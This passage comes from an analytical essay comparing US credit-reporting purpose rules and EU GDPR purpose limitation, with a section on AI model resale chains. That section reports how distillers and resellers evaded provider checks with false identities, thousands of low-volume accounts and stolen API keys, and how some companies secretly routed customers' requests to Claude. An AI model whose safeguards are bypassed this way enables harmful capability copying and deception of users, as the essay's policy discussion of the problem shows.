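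The CFPB withdrew the proposal on 15 May 2025, saying that it was "not necessary or appropriate at this time". Commenters had questioned whether the Act gave the CFPB the power to make the rule, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance and Proposed Rules on Data Broker, Video Game Payments* (2025). Their objection had merit. Kuehn and colleagues explain that courts had long held that whether something is a consumer report depends partly on the seller's intention, and the proposal would have dropped that test. Congress could change the definition with less legal risk than the CFPB could.

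The CFPB also dropped six lawsuits with FCRA claims in the first five months after the change of administration, according to the law firm Goodwin, and it cannot bring them again. At least one involved permissible purpose. The CFPB had accused Acima, a lease-to-own company, of obtaining lists of people selected by their credit data and using them for general marketing instead of firm offers. The court never decided whether Acima had done this.

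The CFPB continued a case against Experian over how it handles disputes. Goodwin expected any new CFPB cases in 2026 to be about companies that supply data to the bureaus, rather than about who gets the reports. In August 2025 the CFPB proposed to supervise fewer non-bank firms by raising the threshold from $7 million to $41 million a year in receipts from consumer reporting. It estimated that at least six firms would remain above the new threshold.

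Other parts of the government moved the opposite way. Law360's *Compliance Steps To Take As FCRA Enforcement Widens* (2025) reports that a senior FTC official promised in September 2025 to enforce the FCRA. The same month, the president signed a law that narrowed one of the permitted purposes. When someone applied for a mortgage, credit bureaus had been selling that fact to rival lenders, and some applicants received dozens or hundreds of calls and texts. Since March 2026, the bureaus may sell it only to a company that is making a firm offer. The company must also have the consumer's authorisation or fall into one of a few categories, such as the consumer's own bank or current mortgage lender.

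### Complaints, lawsuits and uncounted misuse

While the CFPB was bringing fewer cases, it was receiving many more complaints. Goodwin reports that complaints about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025. The most common complaint was about wrong information, followed by improper use of a report.

The more than sixfold rise in complaints is not a reliable measure of how much misuse increased. The CFPB attributes the rise partly to greater awareness of its complaint system, repeat complaints and the involvement of third parties. It has also acknowledged that consumers use AI tools such as ChatGPT to draft complaints. A consumer who sees an unfamiliar name on her file may also complain without realising that the company had a permissible purpose.

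Private lawsuits have also increased. Consumers filed 8,369 FCRA suits in 2025, according to figures from the data firm WebRecon in Shipkevich PLLC's *December 2025 Litigation Update*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor calculates that this was 37.4% more than in 2024. Its *January Consumer Litigation Filings* (2026) reports 832 suits in January 2026, up 47.5% from a year earlier.

Consumers file about as many FCRA suits in four days as the FTC brought in the Act's first 40 years. Most enforcement now depends on people noticing a problem and finding a lawyer. But the counts of consumer suits include those about errors and mishandled disputes, so they don't show how often people sue over an impermissible purpose. The counts also depend on how lawyers find clients. About 44% of the people who filed suits under the FCRA and two other consumer laws in December 2025 had sued before.

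The number of enforcement actions doesn't show how common improper access is, because it would be much the same whether misuse was rare or was common but small in scale. Most of the known cases were easy to notice. Trans Union and Instant Checkmate advertised what they were selling, Clarity left 190,000 inquiries on people's files, and ChoicePoint received subpoenas. A bank employee who looks up a former wife one time leaves a single entry that resembles thousands of legitimate ones.

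No one knows how much misuse the Act has prevented. It probably deters large companies, which have money to lose and leave records, from asking for reports they plainly have no right to. To measure this, researchers would need to know how those companies would have behaved without the Act, but no comparable American credit market has operated without it since 1970.

Vetting would be easier to measure. Each year, a regulator could repeat the experiment that a television reporter ran before the Act, this time with fictitious landlords and lenders, and publish how many agencies approved them. The results would show whether an agency's checks can stop the kind of applicant that ChoicePoint approved, though not what real customers do with their reports.

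## What happens to a purpose rule when access is resold?

Credit information often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. A mortgage broker may buy a report from a reseller that buys reports from the three national bureaus and combines them into one. The bureaus never deal with the broker, so they can't easily check what it wants the report for. In 1996 Congress added section 1681e(e) to the FCRA to cover such chains.

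### The reseller's duties

Under this part of the U.S. Code, a reseller may not obtain a report unless it tells the original agency who the end user is and each permitted purpose for which they will receive the report. If the reseller's customer will pass the report on, that customer must identify every end user and certify each purpose and that the report won't be used for anything else. The reseller must make reasonable efforts to verify all this before it resells the report. The same duties apply to "any information in the report", so a reseller can't avoid them by copying the figures into its own document.

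Congress made one exception in 1997. If a federal agency wants a report to decide whether someone should have access to classified information, and certifies in writing that secrecy is necessary, the reseller must keep the agency's identity from the bureau.

Suppose a landlord buys a report from a tenant-screening firm, which buys it from a reseller. The landlord's name and purpose are passed up to the bureau, but the bureau relies on the reseller to check him, and the reseller relies largely on the screening firm. If the screening firm approves a fake landlord, it and the reseller may unknowingly pass his false purpose on to the bureau.

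Before the amendment, the FTC had dealt with resellers one at a time, through consent orders in 1993 and 1994. *W.D.I.A. Corporation, et al.; Proposed Consent Agreement* (1994) sets out the terms for W.D.I.A., a Cincinnati information company that had denied the charges and settled without admitting them. The company had to get a signed certification from each new subscriber, verify the subscriber's business, and visit the premises if it could not otherwise confirm that the business was legitimate. It also had to renew the certifications every year and keep the records for five years.

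The order set stricter rules for "mixed-use subscribers," such as lawyers, who might have either a permitted or a forbidden purpose. They had to state a purpose for every request. W.D.I.A. had to write to the person described in the report within three business days of supplying it to such a subscriber. The letter had to identify the recipient, any end user W.D.I.A. knew of, and the stated purpose, and give a toll-free number for questions.

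Unfortunately, Section 1681e(e) requires no such letter, so the person in the report has to become suspicious and request her file. But the letters would not have caught every misuse. A landlord who certified that he only screened tenants was not a mixed-use subscriber, so W.D.I.A. could have sent him a report on his daughter's boyfriend without writing to the boyfriend.

### Honest customers with weak security

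In February 2011 the FTC announced settlements with three credit report resellers, SettlementOne, ACRAnet, and Fajilan and Associates, which let mortgage brokers and other customers download combined credit reports from a website. The customers were real businesses with a permitted purpose, but some had no firewall or up-to-date antivirus software. The FTC alleged that hackers broke into customers' networks and used them to get more than 1,800 reports.

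Every certification in these cases could have been true. The brokers wanted reports for mortgage applications, and the resellers may have known who the brokers were. But a certification describes only the account holder, so it doesn't help once somebody else is using the account.

The FTC treated the thefts as a breach of the purpose rule as well as a failure of data security, since hackers have no permitted purpose. In *Statement of Commissioner Brill*, Brill (2011) wrote for four of the five commissioners that the resellers had treated their legal duties as "a paper exercise". The resellers had reviewed their customers' security only cursorily. After they learned that hackers had got in through some customers, they still did not check the others.

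CDIA, the trade association, objected that resellers "cannot be held responsible for the failure of end-users' security programs". It argued that the law did not require resellers to monitor their clients, because the FCRA already gives end users separate duties. In its written reply of August 2011, the FTC agreed that a reseller should not be strictly liable for every security breach at a client, but said that a company selling online access must take reasonable steps to make sure its clients' systems are secure. The FTC had faulted a mortgage lender in 2008 for failing in its duties as an end user, but those duties did not relieve resellers of their own.

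The FTC had the stronger argument. Few resellers could inspect the computers of every broker they serve, but they can set minimum requirements and close accounts. The broker's incentive to protect the reports is weaker than it looks, because the people harmed may never have heard of the broker.

The same month, the FTC gave final approval to orders requiring the three companies to undergo security audits for 20 years. The settlements included no fines. Brill said these were the first cases in which the FTC had held resellers responsible for failures further down the chain, and warned that the commissioners would call for civil penalties in future cases.

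### A false private investigator

Hieu Minh Ngo ran an identity-theft service from his home in Vietnam. He applied for an account with US Info Search, an Ohio data broker, which says it turned him down. *Pointing fingers, Thursday edition* (Dissent, 2014), a post on DataBreaches.net, reproduced a statement by the broker's chief executive, who said the company normally approved only about 20% of business applicants.

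Ngo got the company's data anyway, through a Californian firm called Court Ventures that collected court records. Court Ventures and US Info Search had an agreement that let each company's customers search the other's data. Ngo told Court Ventures that he was a private investigator based in Singapore, and he paid by wire transfer from a bank there. Experian bought Court Ventures in March 2012, and Ngo remained a customer for almost ten months, until the Secret Service told Experian about him. An Experian executive later told a Senate committee that the company had lacked some of the information it needed to vet the purchase fully.

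The government said at Ngo's guilty plea that his customers made about 3.1 million queries over the 18 months to February 2013, according to a transcript obtained by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014). Nobody has published an exact count of the people whose records they took. KrebsOnSecurity thought it could be as high as 30 million, because a single query usually brought up several people. Some news reports said 200 million records were lost, but that is the number of people in US Info Search's entire database. In *The Facts on Court Ventures and Experian*, Experian's spokesman, Tschopp (2014), called the 200 million figure false and said the true number was much lower.

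A volume check like the one for landlords should have exposed Ngo quickly. His customers averaged about 5,700 queries a day, or one every 15 seconds around the clock, which is far too many for a private investigator. According to US Info Search, however, the large payments from overseas attracted the Secret Service's attention.

The chain also made it harder to help the victims. US Info Search said that Experian's system held the record of Ngo's searches and that Experian would not share it. Tschopp said that Experian did not know whose information Ngo had obtained, because the data had come from US Info Search, and that the two companies had not yet found a reliable way to identify the victims. In April 2014, about 15 months after the Secret Service stepped in, US Info Search knew of no effort to notify them.

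The companies described the purpose of their agreement differently. US Info Search said it had supplied data only for identity verification and fraud prevention. Tschopp said the contract let customers find a person's address so they would know which court records to review. Both descriptions could be accurate, but a reseller can hardly hold its customers to a purpose that it and its supplier understand differently.

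### Identity data outside the Act

Section 1681e(e) may not have applied to Ngo's purchases, because it covers only consumer reports. Much of what his customers wanted was identifying information, such as Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses. In a credit bureau's file, the industry calls these details the "credit header". In the Trans Union case, the FTC's commissioners decided that names, addresses and Social Security numbers did not count as consumer-report information. A bureau can therefore sell them for purposes not on the FCRA's list, although other privacy laws may restrict the sale.

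The Act's wording gives some reason to doubt this reading. Section 1681f lets agencies give government bodies a person's name, addresses and places of employment "notwithstanding" the list of permitted purposes. Congress would hardly have needed that exception in 1970 if it had thought the list never applied to such details. But it may have been thinking mainly of places of employment, which reveal more about a person than an address does.

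Credit header data is valuable to criminals. In 404 Media's *The Secret Weapon Hackers Can Use to Dox Nearly Anyone in America*, a reporter typed a name and a state into a bot on the messaging app Telegram and paid $15 in Bitcoin. The bot returned every US address where the person had lived, along with phone numbers, relatives' names and a driving licence number. It sometimes also offered the Social Security number for $20. Its operators advertised it in chat groups used by people who rob and shoot their targets.

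The credit bureaus sell to companies that serve debt collectors, insurers and police forces, not to criminals. Criminals gain access somewhere along this chain, in some cases by using the stolen identities of former police officers.

KrebsOnSecurity (2023) traced one such Telegram bot to USinfoSearch, the broker that advertises "non-FCRA data" and says it refused Ngo. The bot's operator charged $8 to $40 per report and claimed to sell about 500 a day. The broker first suggested that the data might have come from somebody else, but later admitted that the criminals had gained access to the account of a client it had vetted. A manager said the company also turned away several impostors every month, some with forged licences that looked like exact replicas, and that the impostors often tried again within a week.

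The broker seems to have become better at spotting people like Ngo, but it then failed in the same way as the resellers of 2011. This time the FCRA's remedies were mostly unavailable. Someone whose credit report goes to a stranger can find an unfamiliar name in her file, but section 1681g does not entitle her to a list of everyone who has bought her address.

### The companies between a model and its user

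AI models also reach their users through chains of companies. The software firm that sells the hospital its depression-screening app may rent the model from a cloud company, or through a service that connects to many models. At each step, the model's developer learns less about the hospital.

| Layer | What it does | Why the model company may not know the end user |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud marketplace | Sells the model on its own platform | The cloud company signs up the customers |
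| Application builder | Builds a product on the model, such as a screening app | Queries come from the builder's account |
| Router | Connects customers to several companies' models | Queries may come from any of the router's accounts |
| Account reseller | Sells access without permission | The accounts may be false or stolen |
| Agent | Carries out a task by calling models and other tools | The person who set the task may be several steps away |

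*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains how a router handles a query. The customer sends the query with a credential that the router issued. The router checks this credential, swaps it for the credential of one of its own accounts with the model company, and forwards the query. It then passes the answer back to the customer and records the usage for billing. The model company sees only the router's account, much as US Info Search would have seen only Court Ventures.

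Most resale is ordinary business. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists the reasons developers use routers, including lower costs and the ability to switch models when one fails. It also cites the discovery of malicious routers that stole secrets or tampered with a model's instructions to other software. Since a legitimate router already bills each customer for usage, it could probably pass the customer's name and stated purpose to the model provider, as section 1681e(e) requires of companies that resell credit reports.

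A purpose rule is harder to apply to agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly, carry out the actions the model specifies, and send back the results. The purpose is in the initial instruction, and later queries may not reveal it. One might concern a file format and the next an error message. A contractor who runs the agent for a client may not know the purpose.

The account resellers are the least visible layer. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs". An API lets software use a model, and a shadow API offers this access unofficially, through the reseller's own credentials and without publicly disclosing where the answers come from. The researchers identified 17 of these services by searching the published code of research projects, and found that they were used in 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves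 ran 15 of the 17. Eleven used free software that makes it easy to redistribute access, mainly OneAPI and a version derived from it. Four had shut down by the time the researchers finished the paper.

Many customers of these services have legitimate purposes. Most of the papers came from researchers in China and other places where American companies don't sell their best models, and some researchers could not afford the official prices. A rule that restricted purpose instead of location would have let many of them buy access directly, and the resellers would have lost some honest business.

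These customers also can't be sure which model they are buying. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the answers from 24 connections, sold by three of the services, matched the advertised model, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google but about 37% through the resellers. A hospital that unknowingly relied on such a connection might honestly certify its purpose for one model and then treat patients on the advice of another.

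### False accounts and large-scale copying

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but resellers there operate fairly openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes an office building in Beijing where, according to one occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants sell access to Claude.

Some of the buyers are Anthropic's competitors. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to give it similar abilities. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once,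 spread across Anthropic's own service and cloud companies' platforms. It mixed distillation queries with those of unrelated customers, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

The numbers in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) are much larger.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
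| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

Alibaba's operation sent Claude nearly 3 million requests on its busiest day, almost as many as Ngo's customers made in 18 months. This is Anthropic's accusation against a rival, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to particular companies. But OpenAI says it has complained of similar copying since early 2025, and Google has published its own findings, so there is little doubt that such copying happens.

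Nearly all the accounts were opened as Ngo's was, with a false identity that got past the checks on new customers. But unlike Ngo, the operators split the work across many accounts. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through its 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account made fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many private users make. A volume check on single accounts would have missed this. Anthropic has to find connections between accounts, so it looks for shared payment methods, similar timing and repeated prompts.

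The prompts are often harmless individually. In Anthropic's example from February, a user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, a request thousands of real analysts might make. The purpose becomes apparent only when tens of thousands of similar requests arrive from hundreds of accounts.

Resellers have also served more ordinary criminals. Anthropic describes a group of dating apps aimed at Americans, in which Claude played most of the people users could talk to. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and the operators charged users to keep talking. The operators got access through Chinese resellers and switched between accounts. Their instructions to Claude resembled those of a legitimate companion app, and nothing in a single conversation showed that users were paying to talk to people who didn't exist.

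Some resellers used stolen API keys that belonged to real companies. These cases resemble the 2011 ones because the key's owner may be an honest customer with an acceptable purpose. If Anthropic re-examined the owner's application, it would find nothing wrong.

Anthropic now asks for proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that don't supply it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that newer methods have cut the data harvested by copiers by about 90 to 99%, but resale may not have fallen by as much. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, the company's measure is the amount of Claude's reasoning that copiers extract. Anthropic had made that reasoning harder to obtain, for instance by having Claude summarise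 it. This protects the most valuable part of the product but doesn't reveal who is asking or why, so somebody who only wants an answer can still buy one from a reseller.

### Users who don't know which model they are using

Ngo's customers knew they were buying stolen access, but some people who used Claude through Moonshot and DeepSeek apparently didn't know they were using it. According to Anthropic, both companies secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as their own models' work, and saved exchanges for training.

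One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was probably connected to the Chinese military, asked Moonshot's Kimi model to judge from surveillance footage whether a particular person was behaving abnormally, but the request went to Claude. Claude also received a request that engineers working for a Chinese police force had made to DeepSeek, for help with a system that compares people's movements with police records.

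Section 1681e(e) assumes that the end user can say what the information is for and that the reseller will pass this on. The police engineers could not have certified anything to Anthropic, because they thought they were dealing with DeepSeek. To ask them for a certification, DeepSeek would have had to disclose the arrangement. The customers were also harmed, because their confidential data went to a foreign company they had not chosen.

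### Answers with no record of their origin

A credit report is about a named person, and a reseller's copy still refers to her and still comes from accounts that a lender can recognise. An AI model's answer may be advice or code that refers to nobody. The buyer can paste it into another document, where readers won't know which account produced it or what purpose the account holder had stated.

Researchers can sometimes identify the model behind a service by sending it carefully chosen questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Zhang and colleagues used this method, and they caution that a match is evidence of the model's identity but not proof. The method also requires a service that will answer questions. Even if someone could identify the model from a single paragraph of its output, they would still not know who requested that paragraph or why.

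Saved answers are already bought and sold. Anthropic says SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had got them from apps and routing services that recorded their users' exchanges. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reselling service, apparently to collect the conversations. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The original users may have had acceptable purposes, and the buyer of a transcript never needs to send the model company a query.

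This is the closest AI equivalent to the trade in credit headers, where valuable information also circulates outside the rule covering the original product. But a stolen address is only one fact about one person, while a large enough collection of answers can train a new model. Anthropic says its research found that copying a model's general reasoning can contribute to dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the new one. Ngo's customers could look people up only while his account was open, but a company that has finished training on Claude's answers no longer needs an Anthropic account.

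## When does a new use still fit the original purpose?

Unlike the FCRA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no closed list of purposes. Each organisation states its own purposes when it collects personal data, and it may later use the data for another purpose that is close enough to the original.

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". They must decide on a purpose by the time they collect the data, state it clearly, and stay within the law. They may not later process the data in a way that is "incompatible" with that purpose. This wording allows uses that differ from the original purpose but are compatible with it.

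### The five factors

Article 6(4) lists five factors that an organisation must consider before it uses data for a new purpose, unless people have consented to the new use or a suitable law authorises it. The list is not exhaustive.

Suppose a psychiatric clinic records appointments so that its doctors can keep accurate notes. Its transcription software often gets drug names wrong, and the clinic wants to use old recordings to fix these errors. Later, a technology company offers to buy the recordings to train a voice model that it will sell to call centres.

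| Factor | Correcting the clinic's software | Training the commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Close, because doctors need accurate notes to treat patients | Weak, because the model has nothing to do with treating them |
| Context of collection | Patients would probably expect the clinic to fix its own tools | Patients spoke to a doctor in confidence and have never heard of the company |
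| Nature of the data | Health data, which the GDPR specially protects | The same |
| Consequences for patients | Few, if the recordings stay in the clinic | Hard to predict, since strangers will hold the recordings |
| Safeguards | The clinic can limit access and delete the copies after testing | The company can remove names, but a voice may still identify someone |

The software correction would probably pass, while the commercial model almost certainly would not unless the patients agreed to it. The case is harder if the firm that supplies the clinic's software wants to use the recordings to correct the version it sells to every clinic. The patients would benefit a little, but so would the supplier's other customers and its shareholders. Article 6(4) does not weight the factors, so two careful regulators could disagree.

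A new use that passes the compatibility test may still not be lawful. Under the GDPR's preamble, a compatible use needs no new legal basis, but a German court has taken the view that Article 6(4) does not itself authorise any processing. The clinic would also need to satisfy Article 9, which prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, such as the patient's explicit consent.

### Research as a compatible purpose

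The technology company might describe its project as research. Article 5(1)(b) treats scientific and historical research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose, provided there are suitable safeguards. In 2013 guidance, Europe's data protection regulators thought the most important safeguard was not using the data to make decisions about particular individuals. They also accepted that statistics could serve commercial purposes. A call-centre model could meet the safeguard for the patients, because the call centres would use it on other people.

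The European Commission proposed widening this route in November 2025. Under its Digital Omnibus proposal, research would count as compatible regardless of the five factors, and the definition of research would include projects that also have a commercial aim. The proposal would also confirm that developing an AI system can be a legitimate interest, one of the GDPR's legal bases for using data without consent. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on these changes before they become law. If the changes pass, their effect will depend heavily on who decides whether a company's project is research.

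### How specific a purpose must be

A company that writes its own purposes has an incentive to write broad ones. To prevent this, the regulators said in Opinion 03/2013 that a description should be detailed enough for a reader to tell which uses it covers. They thought phrases such as "marketing purposes", "future research" and "improving users' experience" would usually be too vague. They didn't want long legal notices either, since these can hide a purpose rather than explain it. If a company's stated purpose doesn't match what it does, they said, regulators should go by the facts.

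To illustrate compatibility, the guidance uses the example of a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. The shop can clearly use a customer's address for each delivery. If it wants to email the customer offers on dairy products or pass her details to a local butcher, it has to consider more carefully whether the new use is compatible. If it secretly gives bigger discounts to people with Windows computers than to people with Apple ones, that use of their data is very likely incompatible with the original purpose.

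Some regulators have enforced the requirement to be specific. Biega and Finck report that the Dutch authority issued an order against Google in 2014 because "the provision of the Google service" was too vague a purpose. But companies kept using similar language. When Biega and Finck looked at privacy policies a few years later, Google said it collected data "to build better services" and Netflix said it did so to enhance the customer experience.

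"Improving our services" is the most disputed of these phrases. Most personalisation improves a service rather than provides it, since a search engine can rank pages without a record of what each user clicked on last year. Biega and Finck ask whether service improvement can ever be a valid purpose if improving the user's experience is not. They also think a company can easily solve the problem with "skilled legal drafting". A streaming company that says it uses viewing histories to "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely satisfy the regulators without changing anything it does.

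Biega and Finck give an example from Belgium, where the regulator found in 2021 that a school had broken the purpose rule by sending parents an email that showed every recipient's email address. The school had the addresses to keep parents informed, and could have done so without revealing them. Biega and Finck wonder whether the email would have been lawful if the school had also listed networking between parents as a purpose.

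They consider the ban on incompatible uses a much stronger limit than the duty to specify a purpose. A shop that collected an address for billing can't use it to recommend products by location, but if it had planned ahead, it could have listed both purposes from the start. The ban therefore most affects organisations that think of a new use after collecting the data, as AI developers often do.

### Digi's forgotten test database

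The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets the GDPR for national courts. Its 2022 judgment in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* concerned Digi, a large internet and television provider in Hungary. After a server failed in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to find and correct errors, and then forgot about the copy.

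In September 2019 an ethical hacker told Digi that he had accessed its records on about 322,000 people, and sent a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the fault, deleted the database and reported the breach. The Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints, about €250,000, for breaking both purpose limitation and storage limitation, the GDPR's rule against keeping identifiable data longer than necessary.

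Digi argued that the copy had the same purpose as the original, which was to provide customers with the service they had signed up for. The regulator replied that testing was a separate purpose. The CJEU accepted that testing had to be assessed as a new use, but pointed out that errors in the database could disrupt the service. It read the five factors as requiring a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the old and new purposes. It found such a link here, but left the final decision on compatibility to the court in Budapest. The CJEU held that keeping the copy after the tests had ended broke storage limitation, even if Digi had forgotten to delete it.

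The Budapest court cancelled the purpose-limitation finding in March 2023, as Halász explains in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*. The court also suggested that a new use might be acceptable if it satisfied even one of the five factors. That reading is hard to defend, because Article 6(4) mentions encryption as a safeguard, so a company could justify almost any new use by encrypting the data.

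The clinic could cite Digi to support correcting its software, but its case would be weaker than Digi's because the CJEU noted that nothing before it suggested the customer data were sensitive.

### Schrems and personalised advertising

The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems sued Facebook's Irish company, now called Meta, in 2014. Meta was collecting data about what people did on Facebook and, through code embedded in other companies' websites and apps, what they did elsewhere. According to the CJEU press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-446/21* (2024), Meta could use this data to identify Schrems's interest in sensitive topics such as sexual orientation, and could choose advertisements accordingly. Schrems had never mentioned his sexual orientation on his Facebook profile, but he did mention it at a public panel discussion in Vienna in 2019, while criticising how Facebook used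 data.

The Austrian Supreme Court asked the CJEU whether Schrems's remark allowed Meta to use other data about his sexual orientation for advertising. *CJEU* (2024), published by noyb, the campaign group Schrems founded, reproduces the question, which referred directly to Article 5(1)(b). Schrems argued that he had made the remark to criticise Meta, so Meta could not rely on it for a completely different purpose.

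The CJEU agreed that the remark did not authorise Meta to use other data. It also ruled that a social network may not use all the personal data it has for targeted advertising without limits on the time or the type of data. But it based neither answer on purpose limitation. The CJEU's official summary, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024), lists purpose limitation among the subjects of the case but does not include it in the ruling. The limit on advertising comes from data minimisation, the principle that an organisation may use only the data it needs for its purpose. Even a clear purpose such as personalised advertising may therefore not justify using twenty years of browsing records.

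In its final judgment in December 2025, the Austrian Supreme Court ruled that Meta may show Schrems personalised advertisements only if he consents. Meta must also tell him the source, recipients and purpose of each piece of data it has about him (noyb, *Austrian Supreme Court*, 2025). The FCRA gives people no comparable right to learn the purpose.

### Meta's AI training

In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adult users in the EU. Some of these posts were many years old. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for a temporary injunction. The court heard the case on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

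The consumer organisation concentrated on other arguments, and the judges mentioned purpose limitation only briefly, even though the case looks like a textbook dispute about a change of purpose. The judges mainly considered whether Meta could rely on a legitimate interest. They asked whether that interest was real and lawful, whether Meta needed the data, and whether users' interests outweighed its own. This overlaps with the compatibility test, because both depend partly on what people could reasonably expect.

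The judges found that users could expect AI training only for posts made from 26 June 2024, when Meta had originally planned to start. They still allowed Meta to use older posts because those posts were already public, Meta said it would remove names and other direct identifiers, and users had about six weeks to object. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the court also suggested that users are more likely to expect training that improves the product they are using. Meta was planning a separate product, so it had to be more open about its plans, but the court still allowed the training.

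The right to object lets a user keep her own posts out of the training data, but not a photograph of her on a friend's account. Schools and clubs could not object for their accounts. heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the judges thought the ban on using sensitive data about such third parties would apply only once the person asked Meta to remove the data, though they were not entirely sure.

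Other courts may reach a different conclusion. Because the proceedings were urgent, the judges only had to decide which version of the facts was more likely, and heise online's *Urgent decision* notes that both sides can still argue the case fully in ordinary proceedings. The ruling also doesn't help the company that wants the clinic's recordings, because patients did not post them online.

### Developing a model and deploying it

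Before Meta went ahead, Ireland's regulator had asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, how the GDPR applies to AI models. In Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, the board accepted that developers could have a legitimate interest in training models on personal data. It told regulators to judge what people expected by considering factors such as whether the data were public, what privacy settings the service offered, and whether people had given the data to the developer directly.

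The board distinguished between developing a model and deploying it, but left regulators to decide case by case whether these are separate purposes. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) go further in *Purpose Limitation and Machine Learning Under the GDPR*, arguing that training, validating and applying a model may each involve a new purpose. Their approach would make it harder for a company to get approval for a harmless stage and treat the rest as included.

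The board also considered that the GDPR would not apply to operating a model if this involved no personal data. A call centre would still need a lawful purpose for recording its callers, but the purpose for which the patients had originally spoken would no longer restrict the model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending purpose limitation to trained models to close this gap.

### Fines and delays

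Regulators have fined organisations for breaking purpose limitation, sometimes in simple cases. Biega and Finck mention a Spanish bank that was still processing a customer's data sixteen years after the customer had left. But the number of such fines is a poor guide to how well the principle works, because a regulator may cite several principles in one decision. In 2020 Hungary's regulator fined Digi partly for breaking purpose limitation, and the fine was the highest it had yet imposed under the GDPR. By June 2023 the regulator had reissued the fine for poor security and keeping data too long, and Halász reports that it was still 80 million forints. Dropping the purpose-limitation finding had reduced it by only a fifth.

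These cases varied widely in length. The Cologne court issued a provisional decision eleven days after the application. Digi's case lasted three years and nine months from the report of the breach to the second fine. Schrems waited eleven years, during which his case went to the Austrian Supreme Court three times and to the CJEU twice. According to noyb, the case cost more than €200,000, and he won €500 in damages. Schrems concludes that a lawsuit under the GDPR is "ruinous" for an average person. Few people would have continued for half as long. His case was unusually large, though, and part of the delay came from arguments about whether an Austrian court should hear it.

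Secrecy may be a bigger problem than delay. Biega and Finck write that there are "virtually no means" of checking whether a company's stated purposes match what it does with the data. The Hungarian regulator found out about Digi's test database only because a hacker had got into it. Meta's plan to train on public posts, by contrast, reached a court before the training started because Meta had announced it.

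### Does machine learning defeat the principle?

Some critics think better enforcement of purpose limitation would be pointless because the principle is out of date. Biega and Finck quote several of them. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Yann Padova argued in 2016 that big data can reach its potential only if organisations reuse data for different purposes "over and over again". Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins wrote the same year that purpose limitation "will have to be abandoned".

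Funta and Kohlenz want to keep the principle but think machine learning makes the conflict worse. A company that trains a model often can't say in advance what patterns it will find. Shops rarely collect customers' data in order to train models, so using the data for training almost always changes its purpose. For example, a shop might collect an address to deliver a parcel and later use it to train a system that recommends products. Funta and Kohlenz also doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to count as a purpose, and they are probably right, since it is a method that could serve almost any aim.

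Biega and Finck reply that these systems need less data than their owners claim. Researchers showed as early as 2008 that personalised search improved less and less as it used more information about each user. Recommendation systems can also work well after their owners delete old data or even shuffle some data between users' profiles. Biega and Finck attribute the difficulties mainly to weak enforcement, a lack of practical guidance, and the cost of removing someone's data from a trained model. They also acknowledge that using less data can make a system less accurate for some groups than for others.

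This evidence supports data minimisation better than purpose limitation, because a company could train a model on a tenth of the data and still use it for something nobody agreed to. The experiments also involved search and recommendation systems, whose purposes are much narrower than those of a general chatbot.

Biega and Finck propose a way to measure compatibility. A shop might collect product ratings to recommend hiking equipment and then begin to sell hiking clothes. They suggest that the two purposes might count as compatible if better recommendations for equipment go together with better recommendations for clothes. This test works for the shop but would fail badly for the depression detector. A model that becomes better at helping doctors find depressed patients also becomes better at helping an insurer reject them, yet hardly anyone would call those purposes compatible. The test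 leaves out the effect on the person, which Article 6(4) includes but which is much harder to measure.

Purpose limitation doesn't require anyone to list in advance everything a model will learn, which the critics rightly say is impossible. The clinic can say that it is correcting transcripts for its own doctors without knowing which sounds the software confuses. The principle is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developer doesn't know what customers will do with it.

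### Who decides what a purpose covers

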